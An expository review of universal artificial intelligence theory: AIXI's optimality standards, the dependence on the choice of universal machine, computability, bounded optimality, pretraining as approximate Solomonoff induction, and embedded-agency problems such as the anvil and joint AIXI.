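| Standard | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal in the true environment | The highest value in the actual environment from the start | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
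| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy meets it |
| Highest Legg–Hutter score | The highest weighted average over all environments | It depends on the machine |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The agent's average shortfall shrinks to zero over its lifetime | AIXI fails, and success takes dangerous exploration |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall itself shrinks to zero | No deterministic policy succeeds, and success takes dangerous exploration |
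| Sublinear regret | The average reward lost, compared with the best policy, shrinks to zero | It is impossible where a mistake can be permanent |

C was a safe winner over A by the standard of Pareto optimality. Every policy meets that standard once all computable environments count, so it no longer gives us a safe way to compare policies. For any two policies that act differently, we can choose a universal prior that puts nearly all the weight on an environment favouring the first, or one that does the same for the second, so the ranking depends on which prior we choose.

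Economists know a milder form of this problem. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe choice under uncertainty as a two-step procedure. A decision maker first discards any action if another does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. The decision maker then chooses among the remaining actions, for which there are reasonable methods but no single best one. If the possible states are all the computable environments and the actions are whole policies, the first step discards nothing.

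The asymptotic standards are more promising, because they require only that an agent eventually does as well as possible. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI fails even the weak one, and he calls the reason the "good enough effect". Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and another starts a long detour that has never given any reward. AIXI eventually stops trying the detour. If the detour later begins to lead to a reward of 1, AIXI keeps taking the first action and never gets the higher reward.

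To avoid this, an agent has to keep checking throughout its life. Each check loses it some reward, so a deterministic agent falls noticeably short again and again. Lattimore and Hutter proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard. Leike and Hutter later listed the standard as impossible for every agent. A year after that, Leike pointed out in his thesis that the proof leaves open what an agent can do if it acts partly at random.

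Such an agent can do better by checking with probability 1/t at step t. On average, it will check about seven times in its first 1,000 steps and about seven more times in the next 999,000. It never stops checking, but the expected loss from checking at each step shrinks towards zero.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) turns this idea into an agent called Inq. Most of the time Inq takes the action with the highest expected return, as AIXI would. Otherwise it follows an "expedition", a plan of one or more steps that should teach it as much as possible about its environment. At any step, the chance of taking an action from a one-step expedition is at most 1/2, from a two-step expedition at most 1/6, and from a three-step expedition at most 1/12. These limits add up to 1 over all lengths. The chances also fall as Inq expects to learn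 less. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so exploration fades away.

Cohen and colleagues give the best available answer to the problem of the arbitrary machine. They prove that Inq's shortfall shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided that Inq does not become more and more far-sighted over time. A constant discount factor meets that condition. The proof works for any prior that leaves a finite amount to learn and gives the true environment some weight, so the guarantee does not depend on favouring the right environments.

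However, this answer applies only to the infinite future. Leike notes that such guarantees do not depend on what happens in any finite number of steps. An agent that did nothing for a billion years and then began behaving like Inq would have the same guarantee.

Traps are a worse problem. If an agent enters a state where every action gives zero reward forever, it counts as optimal from then on, because zero is the best it can do. An asymptotically optimal agent even has to enter traps, because any of them might contain a hidden reward. Nobody would call a person intelligent for taking such risks. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the dilemma that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore designed to meet the weak standard, must explore even where it calculates that the result will very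 likely be extremely bad.

Leike gets a better result by restricting the environments. He studies Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes and its discounting is suitable, its average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero. So a guarantee that doesn't depend on the machine requires assuming that no mistake is fatal, which is false in the real world.

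### What AIQI adds

AIQI, the agent that predicts its returns without modelling the environment, also keeps exploring, and Kim and Lee state exactly how much exploration it needs. Suppose we want it to end up within 0.1 of the best achievable value, with a discount factor of 0.95. Their theorem then sets these conditions:

- AIQI acts at random in at most one step in 2,000.
- It sorts possible returns into at least 2,000 grades and predicts which grade will follow each action.
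- It counts rewards over at least the next 149 steps when it works out a return.
- It enters actual returns into each of the records it learns from at intervals of at least 226 steps, so that it knows all the rewards involved by the time it needs them.

The remaining condition, that AIQI's predictors include a correct one for its own returns, is much harder to meet. Those returns depend on how AIQI behaves, and its behaviour depends on its predictors. Kim and Lee resolve this circular dependence with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. They also have to assume that such a device can handle the environment.

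Inq has the stronger guarantee, since its shortfall shrinks to zero while AIQI's only has to fall below a chosen tolerance. AIQI shows that an agent can become nearly optimal without a model of the world. AIQI is no safer, because its exploration never fades. If one of two actions is always fatal, AIQI will choose it at random about once every 4,000 steps.

### The dispute over Occam's razor

If no standard of optimality removes the need for a prior, defenders of the score have to justify the prior they use. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor. Dominitz and Manski welcome the attempt to measure intelligence by performance across many environments, but they reject this appeal. They say that people mean very different things by "simplicity", and that they themselves know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They argue that science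 finds simple and complex things side by side, such as the particles that make up galaxies and the cells that make up mammals.

Part of their case does not apply to the universal prior. They criticise the economist Milton Friedman for advising scientists to pick one simple hypothesis when they could make predictions under all the plausible ones. The universal prior already does this, since it discards no computable hypothesis that fits the evidence. Their example of particles and galaxies is also weak, because a short program can produce very complicated results, such as the digits of π.

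Their complaint about vagueness is stronger. Kolmogorov complexity makes "simple" exact, but only after someone has chosen a machine. People who disagree about what is simple can each choose a machine that gives low complexity to the things they consider simple.

Dominitz and Manski quote Tom Sterkenburg (2025), who uses machine learning theory to defend simplicity as a means to an end. He says his argument does not assume that the true or best hypothesis is simple. The argument may justify a learner in starting with simple hypotheses, but it does not obviously justify giving simple environments more weight in a test of intelligence, as the Legg–Hutter score does.

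Defenders of the score also argue mathematically that any prior must give extremely complex environments very little weight. The weights of infinitely many environments must add up to 1, so only finitely many can exceed any given threshold, such as one in a million. All environments beyond some level of complexity must therefore fall below it. But this leaves the order of the first million environments completely open, and it does not require the weight to halve with every extra bit. The argument constrains the weights least for environments with short programs, which contribute most of the score.

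### The search for a natural machine

The most common reply to Leike and Hutter is that nobody would choose their machines. They agree that the machines are unnatural and hope that the examples will guide a search for a natural one. But "natural" is hard to define without relying on taste.

Müller tried to do so by asking how easily machines imitate each other. His rigged machine needs to read only one bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one, because those bits must include the whole random string. If unnatural machines are generally harder to imitate, a random process should rarely reach them.

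He therefore imagined a random walk among universal machines. After a machine reads one bit, it treats the rest of its input as some machine would, perhaps a different one. The walk moves to that machine, which reads another bit, and so on. When both possible bits lead to universal machines, each bit is equally likely. Müller hoped that the walk would eventually spend a fixed share of its time at each machine. Those shares would give natural machines a high probability, and we could average over all machines instead of choosing one.

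Müller proved that the walk never settles. He constructed an endless chain of machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A walk that enters the chain may never leave it. He compares the chain to a computer virus that makes slightly altered copies of itself. The walk settles if restricted to certain smaller sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

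Müller also gives a more general reason to doubt that the dependence on the machine can be removed. Consistently renaming all the strings that the machines print turns any solution into another that is just as good mathematically. The strings are only labels for the things they describe, so the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one set of labels. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence will face this ambiguity. His proof covers only his own method, so the wider conclusion rests on an analogy, though a good one.

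Another proposal is to accept a machine only if it and a trusted reference machine can imitate each other with short translators. This would exclude Müller's example, but it might not exclude the dogmatic prior. Running the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one took ten extra bits. Running the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one takes roughly as many bits as describing the ordinary machine, the favoured policy and the threshold. The policy "always do nothing" and the threshold 1/1000 both have very short descriptions. Leike and Hutter make the simpler objection that someone still has to choose the reference machine.

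### Settling for a convention, or learning from data

We could also give up the search and agree on an ordinary programming language, such as Lisp or Python, much as geographers agreed to measure longitude from Greenwich. Nobody designed Python to give idle agents high scores, and a shared convention would let everyone calculate with the same definition.

Changing the language can reverse the order of two agents, whereas moving the prime meridian changes the longitude of every city but not the distance between any two of them. If a translator between two languages takes 1,000 bits, an environment's weight can differ between them by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. A difference of 1,000 bits matters little when we compare programs that are millions of bits long, but the score depends mostly on the shortest programs, where it can make a large difference. Müller names artificial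 intelligence as a field where the constant matters for this reason.

A convention would be more convincing if the same agents ranked in the same order under several unrelated languages. Agreement would show that the ranking does not depend on one language's quirks, though it would not prove that the ranking is independent of the machine.

The remaining reply is to let experience correct the prior. Adults have years of experience as well as any preference for short programs, and an engineer could likewise show AIXI a long record of someone else's actions and their results before letting it act. The failure arises because an agent that expects punishment for acting never collects the evidence against that expectation. A record of the teacher acting freely and coming to no harm supplies this evidence, and it refutes a prior that predicts immediate punishment for any action.

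AIXI is well suited to this kind of teaching. Kim and Lee recall Hutter's theorem that if any policy can eventually become optimal in every environment of a class by learning from another agent's history, AIXI can too. AIQI lacks this property, because it learns how well actions turned out for the teacher, and the teacher may have followed them up badly. The theorem does not cover the class of all computable environments.

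An opponent can also choose a bad prior that the data don't rule out. If the record covers a million steps, a prior in which the threatened punishment applies only after step 1,000,000 fits it perfectly, and the delay takes only a few extra bits to describe. Data can rule out any particular bad prior, but every finite record fails to rule out others. Dismissing the delayed threat as contrived would again rely on a sense of what is natural that nobody has defined.

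Defenders of AIXI can accept this and say that the machine represents the agent's initial beliefs. An agent that is 99.9% sure an action will ruin it is right to avoid that action, and someone who thinks the belief absurd should object to the belief. This is a good defence of AIXI as an account of how to act on given beliefs, but it gives up the claim that AIXI is, without qualification, the most intelligent agent. Leike and Hutter accordingly call AIXI a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine.

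## Checking whether the definition can be computed, and what it leaves out about computing costs

If researchers agree on one universal machine, every policy has a definite Legg–Hutter score, but they may still be unable to calculate it or to write a program that acts as AIXI would.

### Defined, approximated, computed

Mathematicians can define a value without having any method for finding it, as they have with the Busy Beaver number for 748 states. Sometimes a program can approximate a value in the limit, which means that it prints a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but gives no signal when they have settled. A program can solve the halting problem in this weak sense. It guesses that a given machine will run for ever, runs the machine, and changes its guess if the machine stops. For the five-state machine that holds the Busy Beaver record, the guess is wrong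 until the machine stops at step 47,176,870. If a machine never stops, the guess is right from the start, but nobody can confirm that just by watching it run.

A program can do better with the square root of 2. It can calculate as many digits as we ask for and then stop, so we know how large the remaining error can be. A number is "computable" if a program can do this for it.

The Legg–Hutter score of an ordinary program is harder to compute. We can approximate it from below by simulating more environments for longer, and the running total never falls. The weights add up to at most 1, which limits how far the total can be below the true score. But some of the weight not yet counted belongs to programs that run forever without producing anything, and no program can identify all of them, so this limit on the error need not shrink to zero.

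### How far AIXI is from being computable

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, place AIXI on this scale and compare it with an agent that already knows its environment. If that environment never ends, a program can compute a near-optimal policy, one whose expected return always stays within a chosen margin of the best. The program looks ahead until later rewards are too heavily discounted to matter, estimates each action's value accurately enough to stay within the margin, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

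AIXI has to learn its environment, and no program can compute its actions, whichever universal machine we choose. Suppose some program did. We could then build an environment that runs this program alongside the agent. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program would do, and 1 at every step after the agent first departs from it. AIXI would never depart, so it would always receive 0, and its expected return from carrying on would fall towards 0. But this environment fits everything AIXI has seen, so the environment's weight never falls below its starting value, say 2^(−100). The expected return from departing would therefore stay at or above 2^(−100), and would eventually exceed the expected return from carrying on. AIXI maximises expected return, so it would then depart, which contradicts the assumption.

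Ties between actions make exact AIXI even harder to compute. If the running estimates for two actions agree to a million digits, the true values may be equal or may differ in the next digit, and checking more digits never proves that they are equal. An agent that only needs to be within 0.01 of the best value can choose without knowing whether the two are tied.

Hutter's original formula for AIXI with discounting also has a problem in environments that may stop responding, because it counts only the rewards in histories that continue for ever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 followed by zeros for ever. An agent using the original formula chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter prefer a version that counts every reward the agent receives, which makes the agent choose the first action and is also easier to approximate.

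| Agent | Exactly optimal | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | Computable in the limit | Computable |
| AIXI, counting every reward | Not computable; at most one level above computable in the limit | Computable in the limit |
| AIXI, original formula with discounting | Not computable; at most two levels above | At most one level above; on some universal machines, not computable in the limit |

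"One level above" means that a program could approximate the agent in the limit only with a device that solves the halting problem. "Two levels above" means that the program would need a device that solves the halting problem for machines that have the first device.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal of a perfect agent should at least be computable in the limit, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. Near-optimal AIXI meets this standard if it counts every reward. The standard is low, however, because a robot following such a program would have to act on its current guess about the best action without knowing whether further calculation, however long, would change that guess. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge in *From AGI to ASI* that the computation needed by brute-force versions grows very rapidly for steady gains in intelligence.

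### A score that ignores cost

The Legg–Hutter score depends only on an agent's policy. A program that chooses each action in a microsecond gets the same score as one that takes a billion times as long, about 17 minutes, to choose the same action. This is because the environment in the formal definition waits for the agent to act, unlike a chess clock or an oncoming car.

A defender can reply that efficiency is a separate quantity. The definition can also represent lateness if we count "no answer yet" as an action. The slow program then has a different policy, and a lower score in environments that penalise delay. But this requires specifying which computer runs the program and how fast the environment changes, and the original definition specifies neither.

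Leike and Hutter prove a theorem that shows how little the score depends on how an agent works. For any policy, including AIXI's, there is a computable policy whose score is as close to it as we like. The proof is short:

1. Choose how close the scores should be, say 0.01.
2. Find a number of steps k after which the remaining rewards can make up less than 0.01 of the return. With a discount factor of 0.95, this share is 0.95 to the power k, so 90 steps are enough.
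3. Write AIXI's action for every possible history of fewer than 90 steps into a table.
4. Build an agent that looks up its first 90 actions in the table and then repeats any one action for ever.

This agent and AIXI behave identically for 90 steps, so their expected returns differ by less than 0.01 in every environment. The score is a weighted sum of those returns, with weights that add up to at most 1, so the scores also differ by less than 0.01. The agent is computable because a program can contain any finite table.

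The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point in 1981, when he imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a vast list. Most people would hesitate to call such a machine intelligent. In defence of the score, the agent's table contains AIXI's responses to everything it might observe in those 90 steps, so the agent adapts as AIXI would. Someone would also have to do AIXI's calculations to fill in the table. Even with only two possible observations and two possible rewards, the table would need about 5 × 10⁵³ entries, thousands of times the number of atoms in the Earth.

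The theorem also implies that if every future step counts towards the score, no computable policy reaches the highest possible score. Computable policies can come arbitrarily close to it, so for every computable agent there is another with a higher score, and none can be called "the most intelligent machine".

### What the repairs give up

Any program that replaces AIXI or Solomonoff's method must give up part of the original guarantee. For any computable method of predicting the next bit of a sequence, another program can run that method and always print the opposite bit. This produces a computable sequence on which the method is wrong at every step, whereas Solomonoff's method makes only finitely many errors on any computable sequence.

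Hutter's own fix is AIXItl, a version of AIXI that uses a program only if a proof within a set length limit shows that the program never overestimates its return. Each program may be at most l bits long and take at most t computation steps to choose an action. Each time AIXItl acts, it runs all the qualifying programs. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the return, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. It excludes any program that has no proof within the length limit, however well that program would perform.

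The work per step grows as t × 2^l. A limit of 100 bits, about the length of twelve characters of plain text, allows about 10³⁰ programs. If each runs for a billion steps, a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action. Each bit added to the limit doubles that time. AIXItl therefore shows that a limited form of the ideal is computable, but it is useless as a design.

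Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) changes the starting probabilities instead, giving less weight to environments that take a long time to compute. In a variant that Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter analysed in 2016, a program of ℓ bits that needs t steps to produce the data has a weight of 2^(−ℓ)/t. Running 1,024 times longer therefore reduces a program's weight as much as adding ten bits to its length. Slow programs have so little weight that an algorithm can leave them out and still keep the error within a known limit.

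This makes the predictor computable, but the known method takes doubly exponential time. The number 2 to the power 2ⁿ already has 309 digits when n is 10. The speed prior also assumes that the world takes little computation to simulate, so a world with simple laws that are slow to compute starts with very little weight. It penalises only the environment's computation, so an agent that takes a billion times as long as another to choose the same actions gets the same score.

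More recently, researchers have looked for fast predictors that recognise fewer kinds of pattern. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) measures the complexity of a sequence in ways that are easier to compute than program length. The aim is a predictor whose number of mistakes stays close to that complexity times a factor that grows slowly with the length of the sequence. On sequences that stay simple enough, such a predictor would run in time nearly proportional to their length, but it would lose Solomonoff's guarantee for all other computable sequences.

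### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a more thorough change in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They asked for the best program that a given computer can run, instead of the best policy of all:

p* = argmax(p in P(M)) V(Agent(p, M), E, U)

The symbols mean the following:

- M is a particular computer, with its own speed and memory.
- P(M) is the set of programs that fit on it.
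- Agent(p, M) is the behaviour that results when M runs program p, including any delays.
- E is the environment, or a chosen mix of environments.
- U is the measure of success, and V is its expected value.

Russell and Subramanian illustrated the idea with a machine that sorts mail. Suppose the machine must sort each letter within two seconds. One program takes one second and reads 90% of addresses correctly, and another takes three seconds and reads 99% correctly. The faster program is better, because the other misses every deadline. On a computer twice as fast, the slower program finishes in 1.5 seconds and becomes the better choice. The programs themselves are unchanged, so the Legg–Hutter score could not reflect the change in ranking without a description of the computer.

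Under bounded optimality, a best program always exists, because a computer with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. This avoids the problem of a top score that computable policies can approach but never reach. Finding the best program is hard, though, since one megabyte of memory can hold about 2^(8,000,000) different programs.

Bounded optimality is also defined relative to a computer and a set of environments, so the best agent may change when either does. Russell and Subramanian reduced the dependence on the computer with a weaker, asymptotic standard. A program meets it if, on hard enough problems, it does at least as well on a computer some constant factor faster as the best program does on the original computer. The standard still depends on the choice of environments. Bounded optimality is a better fit for an engineer who knows the task and the available computing power,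 but it does not provide a single scale for general intelligence.

### An early working approximation

The best-known attempt to turn AIXI into a working program is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). It replaces AIXI's two impossible calculations with feasible ones. To learn, it uses context tree weighting, which predicts each bit from the bits just before it and averages over every way of deciding how many earlier bits matter, up to a fixed limit. To plan, it samples possible futures instead of examining them all.

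Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small mazes, tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, a poker game with three cards, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always played rock again after winning with it. The agent started without knowing the rules of any of these games and, with enough experience and search time, came close to the best possible results.

The hardest task was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent received only 16 bits of information at each step, such as whether there was a wall or a visible ghost in each direction. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts for extra points after eating a power pill.

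These results showed that AIXI could inspire a working program, but they are weaker evidence that its theory leads to powerful AI. Context tree weighting cannot learn a pattern that depends on events further back than its limit, and it could never recognise the digits of π. Progress on games soon came from a different approach. Leike cites DQN, a neural network that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen and by 2015 reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. Genewein and colleagues accept that universal AI theory is not the main driver of modern AI.

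### Pretraining as approximate universal prediction

A newer argument connects the theory with how companies train language models. Pretraining gives a neural network huge amounts of text and adjusts it to predict the next piece. If the network gave probability p to what came next, its penalty is −log₂ p bits. The network minimises its average penalty by predicting as an ideal Bayesian would, with prior weights equal to how often each kind of source occurs in the training data.

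Suppose half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that always lands heads. After three heads in a row, the always-heads coin is eight times as likely as the fair one, so the probability of another head is 17/18. A network has to predict this probability to minimise its average penalty. Its weights do not change while it processes the three heads. Training has already built the Bayesian update into the calculation it performs on each input, which is one explanation of how language models adapt to examples in a prompt.

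Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, took this idea to its limit by using a universal machine as the source. They fed it random programs and trained networks on the output. If the programs could be of any length and run for any time, the ideal predictor for this data would be Solomonoff's. In practice, they capped both, and they proved that the ideal predictor under these caps approaches Solomonoff's as the caps rise. Their proof that a trained network would also approach it assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it, and they call these assumptions unrealistic.

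Most random programs produce uninteresting output, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also used programs that were more likely to be interesting, which raised the yield by a factor of 137. They proved that the predictor remains universal as long as every program still has some chance of appearing. Changing the probabilities is equivalent to choosing a different universal machine, so choosing the training data involves the same arbitrary choice.

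In the experiments, the largest networks matched context tree weighting, which is exactly optimal for sequences where each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. Networks trained on universal-machine output also did better on other algorithmic tasks. But transformers trained on sequences of 256 steps failed badly on sequences of 1,024, while context tree weighting works at any length. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, think the likely cause is the way transformers number positions. They conclude more generally that the Bayesian theory provides no guarantees for inputs unlike the training data.

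Their review also covers large language models, where nobody can calculate the ideal predictor. Researchers instead measure compression, because a good predictor can encode data in fewer bits. Chinchilla 70B, a model trained only on text, compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size, compared with 61.7% for the image format PNG. It compressed speech recordings to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. So the model had learned regularities that are useful far beyond text. However, if we include the model's size, the compressed version of each one-gigabyte file is about 140 times as large as the original, and the ordinary formats do far better.

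There is also direct evidence against treating language models as exact Bayesian predictors. When the order of the data does not matter, seeing one more item should not, on average, shift a Bayesian prediction in a known direction. The review cites tests by Falck and colleagues in which the best models systematically violated this property. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) goes further and rejects the comparison with Solomonoff's method altogether. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network, and that real networks fall short of this. The reply is fair, but the theory then needs an account of how much falling short matters.

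Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose average penalty exceeds the ideal predictor's by a small amount, η bits in total. Its extra prediction error is also only about η when averaged over environments weighted by their prior, but it can be as large as about η × 2^K in a particular environment of complexity K. With η = 0.001 and K = 20, that is roughly 1,000, while the ideal predictor's error is on the order of 20.

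Li and Teng's proof uses a predictor that is ideal except after one very rare opening, when it guesses at random for a long stretch. This flaw hardly affects its average performance because the opening almost never occurs. But some environment always begins that way, and there the predictor fails at every step of the stretch. Li and Teng show that infinitely many environments allow failures of this size. Excellent average results therefore cannot rule out such flaws in real language models, though the proof does not show that those models have them.

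### From prediction to planning and continual learning

AIXI predicts and plans, but the pretraining argument covers only prediction. Suppose a model learns from records of experts who looked through a window to find a prize before opening one of two doors, but the records don't mention the window. In the records, the prize is always behind the door the expert opens. A model that imitates the experts may pick the left door at random, treat its own choice as evidence, and become sure that the prize is there. Genewein and colleagues call such mistakes "causal delusions". To avoid them, a model has to learn from the results of its own actions, which a fixed collection of text cannot provide.

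Prediction can replace much of the planning when a good planner has already produced the training data. The review describes a transformer that learned chess from ten million games in which Stockfish, a strong chess program, had rated the positions. The transformer solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles without searching through possible moves. Most of the positions were new to it, so it had not simply memorised the answers. It remained weaker than Stockfish, which had already done the searching needed to rate the training positions.

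Elliot Catt and colleagues designed an idealised agent, Self-AIXI, that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, and proved that its expected performance approaches AIXI's. This suggests that planning need not be a separate component. But Self-AIXI still uses the incomputable mixture of all environments, so the proof does not apply to a trained network.

The review reports that language models in one set of tests could explain perfect tic-tac-toe but did not play it reliably, even when given many expert games. That result is no longer good evidence that such models cannot carry out long tasks. Genewein and colleagues mention AI that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Developers now add reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its actions, and software that lets it use tools and search for solutions.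 It is an open question how closely these additions match AIXI's planning.

Continual learning is another gap. AIXI updates its beliefs from every observation throughout its life, while a language model with fixed weights adapts only to what fits in its context, the text it can take in at once. The theory explains how the model can learn within that context, but not how it could keep what it learned. *From AGI to ASI* lists continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as weaknesses of current models. It says the theory gives some reason to expect that present methods could reach superintelligence, but calls its own arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

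## Checking whether the ideal agent fits inside its own world

The theory of AIXI treats the agent and its environment as separate things that exchange messages. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. A real AI system is an embedded agent, more like a character in the game, because the world it acts on can also change the hardware it runs on.

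Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who have both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make this objection in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They call agents like AIXI "dualistic". A dualistic agent has to be larger than its environment, and rarely reasons about itself, because it is made of different stuff from the things it reasons about. They divide the problem of embedded agents into four parts: how to make decisions about a world that includes the decision maker, how to model a world larger than oneself, how to build successors one can trust, and how to stop one's own parts from working against the whole.

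### Why AIXI cannot represent a world that contains it

AIXI considers every computable environment and nothing else, but no program can compute AIXI's own actions. Suppose an environment contains a second AIXI and shows the first one the second's actions. A program that reproduced this environment would have to compute those actions, which is impossible. The true environment is therefore missing from the first AIXI's hypotheses and has zero weight. Bayes' rule only multiplies weights, so no evidence can raise it above zero.

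The same problem arises, less obviously, in a world with only one AIXI. A full description of that world would include the machinery that selects AIXI's actions, but AIXI's hypotheses leave it out because they take the actions as an input. If AIXI controlled a robot, a hypothesis could describe the robot's arms, the room and the laws of physics, but not the process that chooses the robot's movements.

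Limiting the agent's computing power does not remove the problem. Suppose an agent considers every 20-bit program that takes at most 1,000 steps to produce the next observation. There are about a million such programs, and running them all takes up to about a billion steps, so the agent is far too slow to be one of its own hypotheses.

The theorems about AIXI's learning assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, so they don't apply to a world that contains a second AIXI. AIXI might still do well there if some computable program imitates the second AIXI well enough.

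### An anvil above the computer

Critics say that a robot running a good approximation of AIXI might pull a lever that drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens, because it cannot represent the fact that this computer chooses its actions.

Defenders reply that AIXI only needs to predict that pulling the lever will end its rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows how it could. AIXI's hypotheses include environments that may stop responding, so the probabilities of all the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.1 after the lever is pulled, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.9 as the chance of death. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if death were a state that returns the same observation and zero reward forever.

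Treating death as a reward of 0 works if rewards cannot be negative. If staying alive gives an average reward of 0.3 per step, an agent that knows its environment won't pull a lever that kills it. Subtracting 1 from every reward would normally make no difference, because it lowers the value of every action equally. But staying alive now gives −0.7 per step while death still gives 0, so the agent pulls the lever. The designer can fix this by adding an explicit death state with a reward of −1.

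AIXI also has to learn how dangerous its world is, and surviving gives it misleading evidence. Suppose one hypothesis gives a 1% chance of death at every step and another gives none, and the two otherwise agree. Each step the agent survives multiplies the relative weight of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.99. An agent that initially favoured it 1,000 to 1 would consider the two equally likely after about 690 steps. Only the agent's death could favour the dangerous hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying from the actions it actually takes shrinks to zero, even if the danger is real. It can still believe that some untried action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

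In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that reading the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural as reading it as death. On that reading, how the agent should treat the lever depends on how one chooses to value outcomes the agent knows nothing about.

The defenders' answer therefore works for an anvil that destroys the computer outright, as long as the designer sets the rewards sensibly and AIXI has good evidence about falling anvils before it can reach the lever. Any learner needs such evidence. People who believed in immaterial souls still learned to protect their heads, partly because small injuries hurt. Engineers could similarly lower AIXI's reward for minor damage.

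Partial damage is harder to handle. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions but never predicts them, so it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth and Hutter devised a "hardened" version that recalculates at every step which actions it should have taken so far. If its recorded actions differ, it can treat the difference as a fact about the environment and learn to avoid the rooms.

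### Two AIXIs in a repeated game

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so each player wants to predict the other without being predictable. If both players are AIXIs, neither has the other among its hypotheses. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that simulating the opponent doesn't help, because the first player would have to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end.

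Game theorists already knew this problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who learn by Bayes' rule in a repeated game eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. The proof requires each player's initial beliefs to assign some probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition known as a "grain of truth".

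Small sets of strategies can meet this condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the game repeats forever, and the only strategies are to cooperate until a chosen round, or until someone defects, and defect from then on. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 50 may do best by starting in round 49, which is also a strategy in the set.

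Larger sets usually fail. If a player's best reply is not in the set, adding it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore the other player's best reply, which may also be missing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this loop and concludes that the set must contain, from the start, the best replies to beliefs about the set itself.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent "joint AIXI". It applies Solomonoff's method to the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, as if one program had produced them all. A hypothesis gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as the environment's responses, so the agent's own choices become evidence about its world.

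Researchers had generally assumed that this agent would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter tested it on perhaps the simplest possible environment, in which the action is 0 or 1 and the reward is a copy of the action. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. If the rule takes 20 bits to describe, AIXI's mixture always gives the whole sequence of true rewards a probability of at least about one in a million. For joint AIXI, some infinite sequence of actions drives this probability to zero. Along that sequence, joint AIXI never settles into predicting the next reward with near certainty, however many times the reward has matched the action.

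This sequence of actions has to be incomputable, and an adversary has to choose it. If joint AIXI pressed 1 for ever, which is the best policy here, the whole sequence would be computable and Solomonoff's usual guarantee would apply. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, which makes it hard to prove anything useful about those choices. They don't know whether joint AIXI would produce such a sequence itself. Their theorem therefore removes a guarantee but doesn't show that the agent would act badly.

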